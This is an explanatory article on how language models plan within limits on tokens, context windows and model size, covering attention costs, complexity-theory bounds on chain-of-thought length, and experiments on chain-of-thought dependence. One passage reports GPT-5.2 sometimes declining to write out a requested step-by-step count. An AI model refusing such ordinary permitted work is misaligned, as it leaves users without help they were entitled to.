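# How language models plan ahead under limits on tokens, context and model size

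## Tokens, context windows and the two ways a model can plan

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Planning means fixing something about a later part of the output early enough for the earlier part to lead up to it. Ordinary writing requires this all the time. The start of a rhyming line has to make room for the rhyme, and a proof needs its lemmas in place before the step that uses them. The basic design of these networks has no separate planning stage. The network does a fixed amount of computation, outputs one piece of text and starts on the next, so any planning has to happen either inside that computation or in the text itself. Both are limited, and researchers have studied how far models can plan within those limits and what gets worse when the limits are tighter.

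### How a transformer writes

Language models process text in pieces called tokens. A token can be a single character or a whole word, and long words are split into several tokens. Google estimates that a token in its Gemini models is about four characters, and that 100 tokens are 60 to 80 English words.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that turns each token into a vector of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every token position, and the updated vector is the hidden state at that position. One run through the whole stack is a forward pass. From the last hidden state at the last position $t$, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

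$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_t)$$

The system picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 forward passes, each through the same number of layers, whether the next token is a comma or the result of a hard calculation.

Positions exchange information through attention. In each layer, every position computes three vectors from its hidden state: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The layer compares the query at position $t$ with the keys at position $t$ and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weighted sum of the values to update the hidden state:

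$$\sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query vector. Attention uses only positions up to the current one, since later tokens do not exist yet. It also lets later positions use what the network computed at earlier ones, so a partial plan in the hidden states at token 40 can still influence the choice of token 60.

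Each layer takes its input from the layer before it, at the current and earlier positions in the text. Layer 10, for example, can use what layer 9 produced but never what layer 30 produced. Information from later layers can return to earlier ones only when the network writes a token, which the next forward pass reads in at the first layer. A computation that needs more sequential steps than the network has layers therefore has to go through text at some point.

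Training sets the parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. In next-token training, the model predicts each token in a very large body of text from the ones before it, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability. Makers of reasoning models then add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code with tests. The model produces many attempts, and training makes the tokens of the successful ones more likely. Nobody has to supply the intermediate steps, so training reinforces whatever written working tends to end in a right answer.

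### Four limits that people run together

Remarks that a model "ran out of room" can refer to quite different things.

Model capacity is what the network can store and compute in one forward pass. It depends mainly on the number of parameters, the width of the hidden states and the number of layers, and a user cannot raise it by changing a setting. The parameter count alone can mislead, because some networks store far more parameters than they use on any one token. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for example, describes the model as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer, which routes each token to a subset of its parameters.

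The context window is the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that the model can attend to at once. Anthropic's documentation page for its Claude models, *Context windows*, lists the inputs that count toward this limit, which include the developer's standing instructions, every message, images, documents, tool results and tool definitions. Any reasoning the model produces before its answer counts as output.

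An output cap limits how many tokens a model can generate in a single response. The model's maker sets the maximum, and developers can set a lower limit. In Anthropic's API, reasoning and the answer both count toward this limit.

The last budget covers a whole task. An agent, which is a model that calls tools such as a search engine or a code runner in a loop, may produce hundreds of responses before it finishes. The total number of tokens can be many times the size of the context window, as long as something clears the window along the way. Compaction, for example, replaces earlier context with a shorter summary.

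The system enforces the window and the output cap. If a prompt alone is too long for the window, Anthropic's interface returns an error. If the prompt fits but the prompt plus the requested output cap does not, Claude models from the 4.5 generation onward accept the request, and generation stops if it reaches the end of the window. For older models, the interface rejects the request. A response also stops when it reaches its output cap, even mid-sentence, which is called truncation.

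These limits act from outside the network, and a forward pass has only the tokens in the window to work from. Unless somebody puts the limit into the text, the model can't plan around it, and its reasoning may run to the same length under a cap of 20,000 tokens as under one of 100,000. A stated budget affects the output only as far as training has made the model responsive to it. For some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic inserts the size of the window and then, after each tool call, the number of tokens remaining. For several newer models, it lets developers state a budget for a whole task. A task budget becomes a hard limit only when software around the model counts the tokens and halts the work.

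### A worked example

A prompt of 150,000 tokens is 90,000 to 120,000 English words at Google's rate, the length of a fairly long novel. In a context window of 200,000 tokens, that prompt leaves 50,000 for everything the model writes. If the answer needs 10,000, 40,000 remain for reasoning.

The limit is tighter than the subtraction suggests, because the model reasons before it answers and by default nothing reserves the last 10,000 tokens for the answer. If the reasoning runs to 45,000 tokens, the answer gets 5,000 and breaks off halfway. An output cap can also stop the model before the window is full. With a cap of 30,000 tokens, the 10,000-token answer leaves only 20,000 for reasoning, and 20,000 tokens of the window go unused.

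Now suppose that the model keeps to the plan, using 40,000 tokens for reasoning and 10,000 for the answer, and the user sends another message. Whether that message fits depends on whether the interface keeps the earlier reasoning in the history. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic removes the reasoning of earlier turns, so the conversation resumes at 160,000 tokens plus the new message. For Claude Opus 4.5, which has a window of the same size, the interface keeps earlier reasoning by default. The window is already full, so any new message makes the prompt too long.

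With Sonnet 4.5, a plan that existed only in the reasoning is lost at the next user turn unless the answer repeated it. The plan does survive between tool calls within a turn, because developers have to send the reasoning back with the tool's result. Opus 4.5 keeps the plan in context across turns, which leaves less room to carry it out. Compaction frees up room but loses whatever the summary omits.

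### What each extra token costs

To avoid recomputing the whole text at every step, the system stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every layer. This store grows with each token. For a hypothetical model with 60 layers, eight sets of keys and values per layer, 128 numbers in each vector and two bytes per number, one token takes

$$2 \times 60 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 245{,}760 \text{ bytes,}$$

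about a quarter of a megabyte, where the first 2 stands for the key and the value. A full window of 200,000 tokens then occupies some 49 gigabytes for a single conversation, on top of the memory that holds the parameters.

Attention also takes more computation per token as the text gets longer, so reasoning after a long prompt takes more computation than the same amount of reasoning after a short one. The token at position $n$ is compared with $n$ keys, so the total number of comparisons for a text of length $n$ grows roughly as $n^2$. In the example above, the final 50,000 tokens make up a quarter of the window but account for about 44% of the comparisons, since $(200^2 - 150^2)/200^2 \approx 0.44$.

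Some designs reduce this computation. Google's Gemma 4 alternates layers of full attention with local layers, in which each token attends only to neighbours within a distance $w$. *Primers • Gemma 4* explains that this reduces the computation in the local layers from the order of $n^2$ to the order of $n \cdot w$. I expect this to make a plan written thousands of tokens back harder to use, because a local layer cannot attend to it directly and has to rely on what the full-attention layers retrieve or what nearby positions have passed along.

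Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows, an effect known as context rot, so a model may use a plan poorly even when the window has room to spare. Tokens also cost money. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its current Fable model, lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Anthropic charges for reasoning as output. At those rates, the 40,000 tokens of reasoning in the example cost $1.60, more than the $1.20 for the novel-length prompt.

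### The limits in late 2026

The leading makers have settled on context windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the limits for Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives those for GPT-6 Astra. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the date that model launched on Amazon's cloud service. The output limit for Gemini 4 Argon comes from 杨 (2026), *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, a news report on the Chinese site DoNews.

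| Model | Date | Context window | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 1M tokens | 128K tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 September 2026 | 1,050,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | about 1M tokens | 1,048,576 tokens |

Gemini's input, reasoning and answer all share one window, so a response can approach a million tokens only if the prompt is very short. OpenAI, by contrast, caps GPT-6 Astra's input at 922,000 tokens, the window minus the largest output, so even the longest permitted prompt leaves room for a full-length response.

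Output limits, which cover a model's reasoning as well as its answer, have grown far more than context windows. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family, lists an input length of a million tokens for every model from Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 2.5, but an output length that rises from 8,000 tokens in Gemini 2.0 to 64,000 in Gemini 2.5.

A large context window is also weak evidence of a model's capacity. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same window and output cap for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, but recommends Haiku for fast, high-volume work such as classification and Fable for demanding reasoning.

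### Silent plans and written plans

In the sentence "She balances the company's books, so she must be an accountant," the choice of "an" over "a" depends on the word after it. A person who writes "an" there usually has "accountant" in mind already. A model may do something similar, if its hidden states represent "accountant" before the word appears and that representation causes it to produce "an". Planning this way, in hidden states and without writing the plan down, is called latent planning.

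A model could also arrive at the sentence by improvising. It might produce "an" because "an" is common in such places, and then produce "accountant" because "an" has ruled out "bookkeeper". Since the finished sentence is the same either way, Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define latent planning by what happens inside the network. An internal representation of a later word or idea has to cause the model to produce it, and has to shape the text before it so that it fits. They report such representations of "accountant" in some models of the Qwen-3 family.

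A model can plan in writing by producing visible intermediate reasoning as tokens before its answer, which is called a chain of thought. For a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even, it can list the steps before writing the proof: express the numbers as $2a+1$ and $2b+1$, add them, and factor out two to get $2(a+b+1)$. Once the steps are in the context window, every later forward pass can attend to them, and each new line can start from the result of the last.

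A latent plan uses no tokens, but the model has to form it within the network's limited number of layers and hold it in the hidden states. A written plan can use more computation than one pass through those layers allows, because each token adds another forward pass, but it takes up context window space, time and money. The two also overlap in practice. The model generates the first word of a written plan before it has any written plan to read, so even the most explicit reasoning may depend on some latent preparation.

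Whenever someone sets a limit, they face the question of how far each kind of planning reaches and whether one can replace the other. A developer who cuts the reasoning allowance from 40,000 tokens to 4,000 is betting that the network can do much of what it used to write down without writing it. A developer who switches to a smaller model and lets it reason for longer is betting that written reasoning can replace some of what the larger network did internally.

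## What theory says about how many tokens and how large a window a problem needs

Cutting a reasoning allowance from 40,000 tokens to 4,000 may remove waste, or it may remove steps that the answer depends on. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, offers a partial way to tell which. Its results describe how fast the chain of thought and the context window must grow as the input gets longer. Here $n$ is the length of the input. A quantity is $O(n)$ if it grows at most in proportion to $n$, $\Omega(n)$ if it grows at least in proportion, and $\Theta(n)$ if both hold. The notation drops constant factors, which matter a good deal when applying the theorems to a real model.

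### What one forward pass can compute

Theorists model a forward pass as a circuit, a network of simple gates in which each gate takes its inputs from earlier ones. Because the number of layers is fixed, a longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper. If the model stores each number with about $\log n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the input, its forward pass falls in a class of circuits called $\mathsf{TC}^0$. These circuits have constant depth, and their size grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. Their gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.

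*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists counting, sorting, multiplication and division among the problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. The class probably lacks any way to carry out a long series of steps in which each depends on the one before. An example is working out where each of five cups ends up after a list of $n$ shuffles. Following the shuffles one at a time takes $n$ steps. Combining them in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, reduces the depth to $\log_2 n, but that still exceeds any fixed number of layers once the list is long enough. Most theorists conjecture that no constant-depth shortcut exists, written $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$. *Ceiling of a Task* still listed the conjecture as open in September 2026.

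Under this and similar conjectures, a transformer that answers immediately cannot simulate every finite-state machine, a device with a fixed set of states and a rule for changing state as each symbol arrives. The cups are an example, with one state for each arrangement. Such a transformer also cannot decide in general whether a directed graph has a path from one node to another. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) found in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that how far a chain of thought lifts these limits depends on the chain's length.

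To simulate a finite-state machine, the transformer writes down the current state after each input symbol, and the next pass starts from there. Merrill and Sabharwal extend the idea to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which read and write one cell of a long tape at a time according to fixed rules. They construct a transformer that simulates $t$ steps of such a machine with $t$ reasoning tokens. In the other direction, they bound what any transformer can do with $t(n)$ tokens:

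$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

Here $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set of problems that some transformer solves with $t(n)$ reasoning tokens, and the outer classes contain what a Turing machine can solve in that much time or that much memory. A second upper bound limits the transformer to roughly $t(n)^2 + n^2$ steps of Turing machine time. Together these give a scale:

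| Reasoning tokens | What they allow | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most $\mathsf{TC}^0$ (counting, sorting, multiplication) | Simulating every finite-state machine* |
| About $\log n$ | Little more, with no known example where they help | Finding paths in directed graphs* |
| About $n$ | Simulating every finite-state machine | Parsing every context-free grammar, unless a near-quadratic method exists |
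| About $n^2$ | Finding paths in directed graphs | Problems that take much more than $n^4$ time |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in $\mathsf{P}$ | NP-hard problems, unless $\mathsf{P} = \mathsf{NP}$ |

\* Under standard complexity conjectures.

$\mathsf{P}$ is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input length. Many scheduling and route-planning problems are NP-hard, so if $\mathsf{P} \neq \mathsf{NP}$, as is widely believed, no transformer can solve every instance of them with a chain of polynomial length.

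The results in the middle column depend on more conditions than those in the right-hand column. Merrill and Sabharwal's simulations use an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified normalisation step, but their limits hold with or without those changes. Both sets of results allow numerical precision to grow with the length of the text, which doesn't happen in any deployed model.

### How many tokens a particular problem needs

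The table is too coarse for setting a budget. It implies that a model needs no reasoning to decide whether a list of bits contains more ones than zeros, because majority is one of the gates in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Yet when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tries this with its reasoning switched off, its accuracy falls to chance well before the list reaches 101 bits. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different bottleneck, the amount of information that can move from one part of the text to another during a single forward pass.

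Their model is the bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO, which Schnabel and others had proposed a year earlier. Cut the input anywhere, after position $k$. Information from before the cut can reach the other side by two routes. One is a summary of $a$ bits, which a function $f$ computes from the prefix with no access to what follows, just as the hidden states at early positions cannot depend on later tokens. The other is attention. A function $g$ scores each token of the prefix in light of the suffix, and the $b$ highest-scoring tokens cross the cut intact. A last function $h$ must then give the right answer $p$:

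$$h\big(f(x_1 \dots x_k),\; G,\; x_{k+1} \dots x_n,\; k\big) = p(x_1 \dots x_n)$$

where $G$ is the set of attended tokens. The equation has to hold for every cut, and however ties between scores fall. Otherwise the three functions can be as powerful as anyone likes, since the model restricts communication alone.

A problem is BAPO-easy if some fixed $a$ and $b$ are enough at every input length. Parity (whether the number of ones is odd) needs one bit of summary. Looking up the entry at a given position needs one attended token. Majority is BAPO-hard because the summary would have to record how far the ones lead the zeros in the prefix, and that number takes more bits as the list grows.

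Tomlinson and colleagues add a chain of thought by having such a system produce one reasoning token at a time, always with the same $a$ and $b$, and append each token to the text. They also keep the chain's vocabulary proportional to the input's, so that a single token can't hold an arbitrarily large count. Under these conditions, they prove that majority needs $\Omega(n)$ reasoning tokens.

The argument uses the pigeonhole principle, as the case $a = 1$ illustrates. Suppose that some system solves majority with a chain much shorter than the input. Take three prefixes that begin with the same padding, which has equally many zeros and ones, and end in 111, 011 and 001. A one-bit summary has only two values, so at least two of the prefixes produce the same summary. Say these are the ones ending in 111 and 011, and append 001 to both. The padding cancels out, leaving four ones against two zeros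 in one input and three against three in the other, so the correct answers differ.

Since the summaries are the same, the system can only distinguish the two inputs through the tokens it attends to. But whoever builds the counterexample knows the scoring function $g$ and can put padding where the scores are highest, so the system attends only to tokens that both inputs share. It therefore writes the same first reasoning token for both. That token changes the suffix, which changes the scores, so each later step needs its own padding. If the chain is short compared with the input, there is room for all of this padding. The two chains then match token for token and end in the same answer, which is wrong for one of the inputs. Only a chain whose length grows in proportion to $n$ can exhaust the padding. For larger $a$, the same construction uses $2^a + 1$ prefixes, so at least two must share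 one of the $2^a$ possible summaries.

The same kind of argument works for two other problems. Triplet matching is the problem of deciding whether any two numbers in a list and the last number sum to zero modulo $m$. The last number can take $a + 1$ values, and for each value the prefix either contains a matching pair or does not, so there are $2^{a+1}$ prefixes to distinguish, twice the number of summaries. Graph reachability is the problem of deciding whether a directed graph has a path from one node to another. The counterexample is a set of parallel paths. Rearranging the links between two neighbouring layers changes which start leads to which end, and there are more rearrangements than summaries. The bound for this problem is linear in the number of edges.

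The constants in these bounds are tiny. The majority proof shows that a transformer needs at least roughly one reasoning token for every $2^{2a+2}\,b$ input tokens, which is one per 16 when $a = b = 1$. If a real transformer could reliably pass on a 10-bit summary and 10 attended tokens ($a = b = 10$), the bound would fall to one per 42 million, far more input than any current context window holds. The theorem therefore shows that no fixed number of reasoning tokens is enough for inputs of every length, but a developer can't use it to work out how many tokens a list of 100 bits requires.

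Explicit procedures give upper bounds on the number of tokens needed. For majority, the model can write a running count, which takes about $n$ tokens if each count fits in one token and $O(n \log n)$ if the counts are written in binary. For triplet matching, it can write the partner each number would need and whether the list contains that partner, which takes two tokens per number. A graph search over $n$ nodes takes $O(n^2)$ tokens, which matches the lower bound only when the graph has about $n^2$ edges.

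Tomlinson and colleagues had to close a loophole in the original BAPO to make these upper bounds meaningful. In that model, a chain that copies out the input once, in $n + 1$ tokens, solves any yes-or-no problem, including ones that no computer can solve. This works because wherever the cut falls, one side holds a complete copy of the input, and the functions on that side have unlimited power. Their restricted version requires the summary to be computable under the same bandwidth limits. The lower bounds hold even without this restriction, which makes them stronger.

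### When a short chain is enough

A BAPO-hard problem doesn't always need a chain as long as its input. In pointer chasing, the input is a list in which every entry gives the position of another entry. The task is to start at position 1, go to the position written there, and repeat $\kappa$ times. A chain listing each position reached needs only $\kappa$ tokens, since each step attends to a single entry. With 10,000 entries and 100 jumps, 100 tokens suffice, although almost any entry could affect the answer. If the number of jumps grows like $\log n$, a logarithmic chain helps, at least in the BAPO model, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal had found no example of this in their model.

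Majority has the opposite structure, because every entry contributes a little to the answer and none can be skipped. For a planning task, this suggests looking at how many intermediate results depend on one another and how much of the input they have to combine, since prompt length alone may be a poor guide to how much reasoning the task needs.

How many tokens a problem needs also depends on which simplified transformer the theorist studies. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) considers networks in which each attention head attends only to the highest-scoring position. It proves that if such a network solves a problem with a chain that grows more slowly than the input, then one can fix a small share of the input symbols, say 10%, so that the answer no longer depends on the rest. This is easy for the AND of many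 bits, since a single zero settles the answer. It's impossible for parity because flipping any remaining bit flips the answer, so parity needs a chain of length $\Omega(n)$ in this model. The proof doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture.

The result isn't obvious even though each head attends to only one position, because the whole input determines which position that is. This is how a single head can compute AND without any chain. The proof fixes enough symbols to capture the attention of all the heads, after which each hidden state depends on only a bounded number of the remaining inputs. A short chain then can't gather information from all those inputs. Amiri and colleagues also derive linear lower bounds for multiplication, median finding and reachability. For problems that a finite-state machine can solve, they find that the network needs either no chain or one of at least linear length.

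So parity requires no chain of thought in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ or the BAPO model, but it requires a chain as long as the input under hard attention. Training experiments are closer to the hard-attention result, since transformers struggle to learn parity on long inputs unless they write intermediate steps. Amiri and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 500 bits, with chains that recorded the running parity only at every $k$-th bit, and the networks succeeded for $k$ up to about 3. They connect the difficulty to sensitivity, the number of single-bit changes that flip the answer. Earlier work had found that highly sensitive functions force a transformer into very sharp minima of its training loss, which ordinary training tends not to find. Theories of what circuits can express don't account for this difficulty in learning.

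### Tests on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Tomlinson and colleagues tested their three BAPO-hard problems on GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used inputs of size 5, 11, 25, 51, 75 and 101, with 250 yes-instances and 250 no-instances at each size. For majority, they made the numbers of ones and zeros in each list as close as possible, so that changing one bit could change the answer. For reachability, they kept the number of edges to at most three times the number of nodes, so that the prompt's length grew linearly with the number of nodes.

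Accuracy fell quickly towards chance as inputs grew when GPT-5.2's reasoning was switched off or Gemini's was held to its minimum of 128 tokens. At the low, medium and high reasoning settings, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect on all three problems, and the number of reasoning tokens it used rose roughly linearly with input size. When Gemini could choose how long to reason, it used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on majority and on triplet matching at size 101, but still got only about 75% of the larger majority lists right. On BAPO-easy tasks, such as finding a maximum or checking whether two strings are equal, models could be nearly perfect without reasoning, and they did not reason for longer on longer inputs.

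The split between easy and hard problems is the best evidence here for the BAPO model, because a theory based on $\mathsf{TC}^0$ alone would not have classed majority as hard. The linear growth is weaker evidence. The obvious procedure of going through the list item by item would produce it whether or not a shorter chain exists, and at 101 items the proven minimum length is very small.

Tomlinson and colleagues tested the effect of limiting reasoning length by switching off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asking it to reason in its visible output in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On triplet matching and reachability, reasoning in 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and performance declined as the inputs grew. With 200 words, the model was nearly perfect even on inputs of size 101.

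Tomlinson and colleagues conclude that the two shorter limits lie below what the problems require, but this may be too strong. Prompting tests only the procedures that the model uses. A word limit also restricts tokens only loosely when the model writes sums and arrows. The instances are easier than the worst cases in the proofs, since random extra edges create shortcuts through the graph. The success at 200 words is more informative, because it shows that much of the longer internal reasoning was unnecessary. A developer could cut that reasoning by a constant factor, but the theorem implies that no fixed limit would keep working as the inputs grew.

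Oddly, reasoning in the visible output hardly helped on the majority task, even when the prompt told the model to follow a short, simple chain, counting one bit at a time. GPT-5.2 often jumped to a wrong total, and sometimes it declined to write out a step-by-step count. Tomlinson and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained or instructed the model not to disclose its reasoning. The same model was nearly perfect with internal reasoning, so lack of capacity didn't cause the failure.

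### How large the window has to be

So far the whole chain has stayed in view. A long computation doesn't need all of its history, though, any more than a person adding a column of figures needs every earlier subtotal. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, ask how large the context window must be if the model may write as many tokens as it likes and each new token depends only on the last $s$. Their transformer has a fixed number of parameters and fixed precision, whatever the length of the input. For any window size $s(n)$ of at least $n$, they prove

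$$\mathsf{WINDOW}[s(n)] = \mathsf{SPACE}[s(n)]$$

The left side contains the problems that such a transformer can solve with a window of $O(s(n))$ tokens, and the right side those that a Turing machine can solve with $O(s(n))$ cells of tape. The window has to grow with the memory a computation needs, regardless of how long the computation runs.

A Turing machine can solve any problem that a language model with a window of $s(n)$ tokens can, using the same amount of memory. It can keep the last $s(n)$ tokens on its tape, compute the next token, erase the oldest and repeat.

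For the other direction, Li and Wang treat the window as a queue, with the oldest token at the front. Each token records one cell of the Turing machine's tape and the machine's current state. To produce the next token, the transformer attends to the oldest one, applies the machine's rule and writes the updated cell at the back of the queue. The oldest token then leaves the window. The transformer keeps copying the tape forward with small changes, so the last $s(n)$ tokens always contain everything the computation still needs.

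To reach a cell far from the front of the queue, the model has to copy the whole queue, so simulating a single machine step can take about $s(n)$ tokens. A computation of $t(n)$ steps therefore takes $O(t(n) \cdot s(n))$ tokens. Ignoring constants, a million steps on 10,000 cells of memory would fit in a window of about 10,000 tokens, but the chain could be ten billion tokens long. A construction that keeps the full history needs a window of more than a million tokens.

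*Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduces the tokens needed per machine step from $s(n)$ to $s(n)^c$ by using many queues of increasing size. The cells near the machine's current position sit in short queues that come round quickly, and distant cells sit in longer ones. Moving data between levels takes more work for the long queues but is rarely necessary. Adding attention heads and layers makes $c$ as small as desired. For a two-tape machine, $c$ is 12 divided by the product of heads and layers. With a product of 6,000, which Li and Wang consider typical of modern models, the factor $s(n)^c$ is at most 2 for any memory up to $2^{500}$ cells. Each token also attends to only a few earlier ones at fixed distances, so general computation doesn't require full attention, whose computation grows quadratically with context length.

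Planning can require far more time than memory. Li and Wang give the example of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing crates around a warehouse. The memory needed to solve it grows only as a fixed power of the puzzle's size, but theorists believe that the time grows faster than any such power. A moderate context window would therefore be enough to search for a solution, but the model would use up its token budget long before it finished searching.

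### Trading tokens for repeated layers

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times before it writes each token. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) uses this to move part of the queue simulation out of the text and into the hidden states. If the block runs $L$ times per token, each token covers $L$ steps of the queue machine, so the window and the number of generated tokens both shrink by a factor of $L$. The window becomes $O(s(n)/L)$ and the number of generated tokens becomes $O(t(n)\,s(n)^{1/k}/L)$, where $k$ is the number of queue levels and $L$ can grow no faster than $s(n)^{1/k}$.

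Only the visible text shrinks. Each position in the window now stores a separate set of keys and values for each of the $L$ rounds, so the total memory still grows with $s(n)$, and each token takes $L$ times as long to compute. Anyone paying by the token would save money, but the computer would do much the same work. The length of a chain therefore doesn't necessarily show how many sequential steps a model has performed.

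Zhou and Lu assume that the stored keys and values already contain the input in the right arrangement when generation starts, but do not show that reading an ordinary prompt would produce that arrangement. They ran no experiments, and present their suggestions for real models as conjectures. One is that such a model would be hard to train, because next-token prediction would supervise only every $L$-th step.

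### A fixed window with summaries

Deployed models have a fixed-size window, and many systems use compaction when it fills up. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, analyse what the whole system can compute. The system consists of one transformer with a fixed window of $N$ tokens and fixed precision, a rule for choosing tokens, and a context manager that decides what goes into the window. In their model of compaction, the transformer replaces a full window with a short summary and then reads more of the input. They prove that this system has only constant memory, so it can recognise only what a finite-state machine can. It therefore cannot check whether two strings of arbitrary length are the same.

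The reason is again the pigeonhole principle. Suppose the system has to compare two long documents, which it reads one after the other. By the time it reaches the second, it has only a bounded-length summary of the first. There are more possible documents than possible summaries, so two different documents must have the same summary, and the system will treat them alike.

Constant memory can still be large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 200,000-token window can hold about 400 kilobytes of information, and the number of distinct states has about a million digits. A 5,000-token summary can carry at most about 10 kilobytes, and ordinary prose carries far less than that. A plan compacted into a summary can therefore fail well before the theoretical limit.

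The result changes with a different context manager, studied by Cui and colleagues, that keeps the whole text in a queue outside the window. At each step the transformer reads the first $N$ tokens, the manager removes the first of them, and the new token goes to the end of the queue. A token is lost only if the transformer fails to copy it, so the system has memory proportional to the length of the input. In principle, a window of two tokens is enough for this. If the system can also read and write an external memory, it can carry out any computation. Several later designs use a series of short windows to train models to reason for longer than one window allows.

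This is consistent with Li and Wang's theorem, which lets the window grow with the input while the parameters stay the same. Cui and colleagues fix the window first and then let the input grow. If Li and Wang's window also stayed at $N$ tokens, the Turing machine that imitates the model would need only a constant amount of tape, and the same limit would apply. Cui and colleagues accept such theorems as statements of how much window a computation needs, but they object to the common reading of them as proof that a deployed language model can compute anything.

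### Limits that training cannot remove

Each positive result above shows that hand-chosen weights can make a transformer run a given algorithm correctly on every input. These results don't show that training would find those weights, and a trained model may not use a procedure even when it is available, as when GPT-5.2 did not count bits. Impossibility results carry over to trained models more easily, because if no choice of weights lets a single forward pass solve a problem, no training method can produce weights that do.

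He and colleagues build their theory on this asymmetry. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any circuit of a given constant depth and polynomial size can reach on it. A procedure that runs a transformer a constant number of times is such a circuit, so its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. Replacing a model's chain of thought with filler tokens or a restatement of the question leaves only a constant number of passes between the question and the answer, so the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling then either.

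They also prove that no constant-depth computation can produce chains close to those of a model that exceeds the ceiling. The gap in accuracy limits how closely the chains can match. On a task where exceeding the ceiling requires sequential work, this rules out compressing the chain into a constant number of tokens or of a looped transformer's latent steps. Other parts of the chain may still be removable.

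The test case is the shuffled cups, restricted to the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce (the group $A_5$). Guessing gives an accuracy of 1/60, or about 0.0167. If a slightly stronger form of $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$ holds, no constant-depth circuit does noticeably better on long inputs. In experiments by He and colleagues, four-layer transformers trained to write the running result after each rearrangement were always right, at every length up to 128. When filler, random tokens or a template replaced these running results, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, about the same as guessing.

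Networks trained without a chain of thought could track only the beginning of a sequence. Those with two layers followed about 8 rearrangements, those with four about 30 and those with eight about 110, so each doubling of depth increased the number a little less than fourfold. Greater capacity therefore replaces some written reasoning, but only up to a sequence length that depends on the network's depth.

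Some of the results suggest a failure of training rather than a theoretical ceiling. Networks trained by He and colleagues on chains that recorded only every $k$-th result all stayed at the level of guessing. The theorem doesn't predict this for small $k$, because a four-layer network that can follow 30 rearrangements is deep enough to combine a few of them between one written token and the next. On another group of 60 elements, a constant-depth circuit could reach perfect accuracy, but networks without a chain got only a quarter right at length 128 because training didn't find that circuit.

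He and colleagues gave larger models, Qwen3 with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the same task in words, as a series of rotations of an object. With its full chain of thought, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time for four rotations and 29% for eight. Without a chain, or with filler in its place, no model exceeded 3% at any length. The theorem is consistent with this collapse but doesn't explain it, because even a small network can combine four rotations in one pass, and the models did just as badly on groups that a constant-depth circuit can handle.

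Nobody knows how many mathematics problems a model could solve without a chain of thought, so experiments can only show how much current models depend on theirs. He et al. tested Qwen3-32B and three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and on two sets of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Replacing the chain with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, and by 69 to 82 points for Qwen3-32B on the AIME sets. The remaining accuracy on MATH-500 ranged from 13% to 33% and was highest for the largest model, while the share of problems that depended on the chain was about the same across model sizes.

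The last theorem concerns the final pass, which produces the answer. The sequential work has to be complete by then, and a single pass must be able to extract the answer from what the model wrote. Shuffling the sentences of finished chains changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling their individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing them. Budget forcing, which here means ending the reasoning at a set point and making the model answer, gave similar results. When Qwen3-32B had to answer AIME 2024 problems after 25%, 50% or 75% of its chain, it got 13%, 33% and 60% right. The shortened chain already contained the answer in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases. The final pass seems to have read out answers that were already there and worked out few, if any, that were missing.

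## Training experiments on whether models prepare for later tokens

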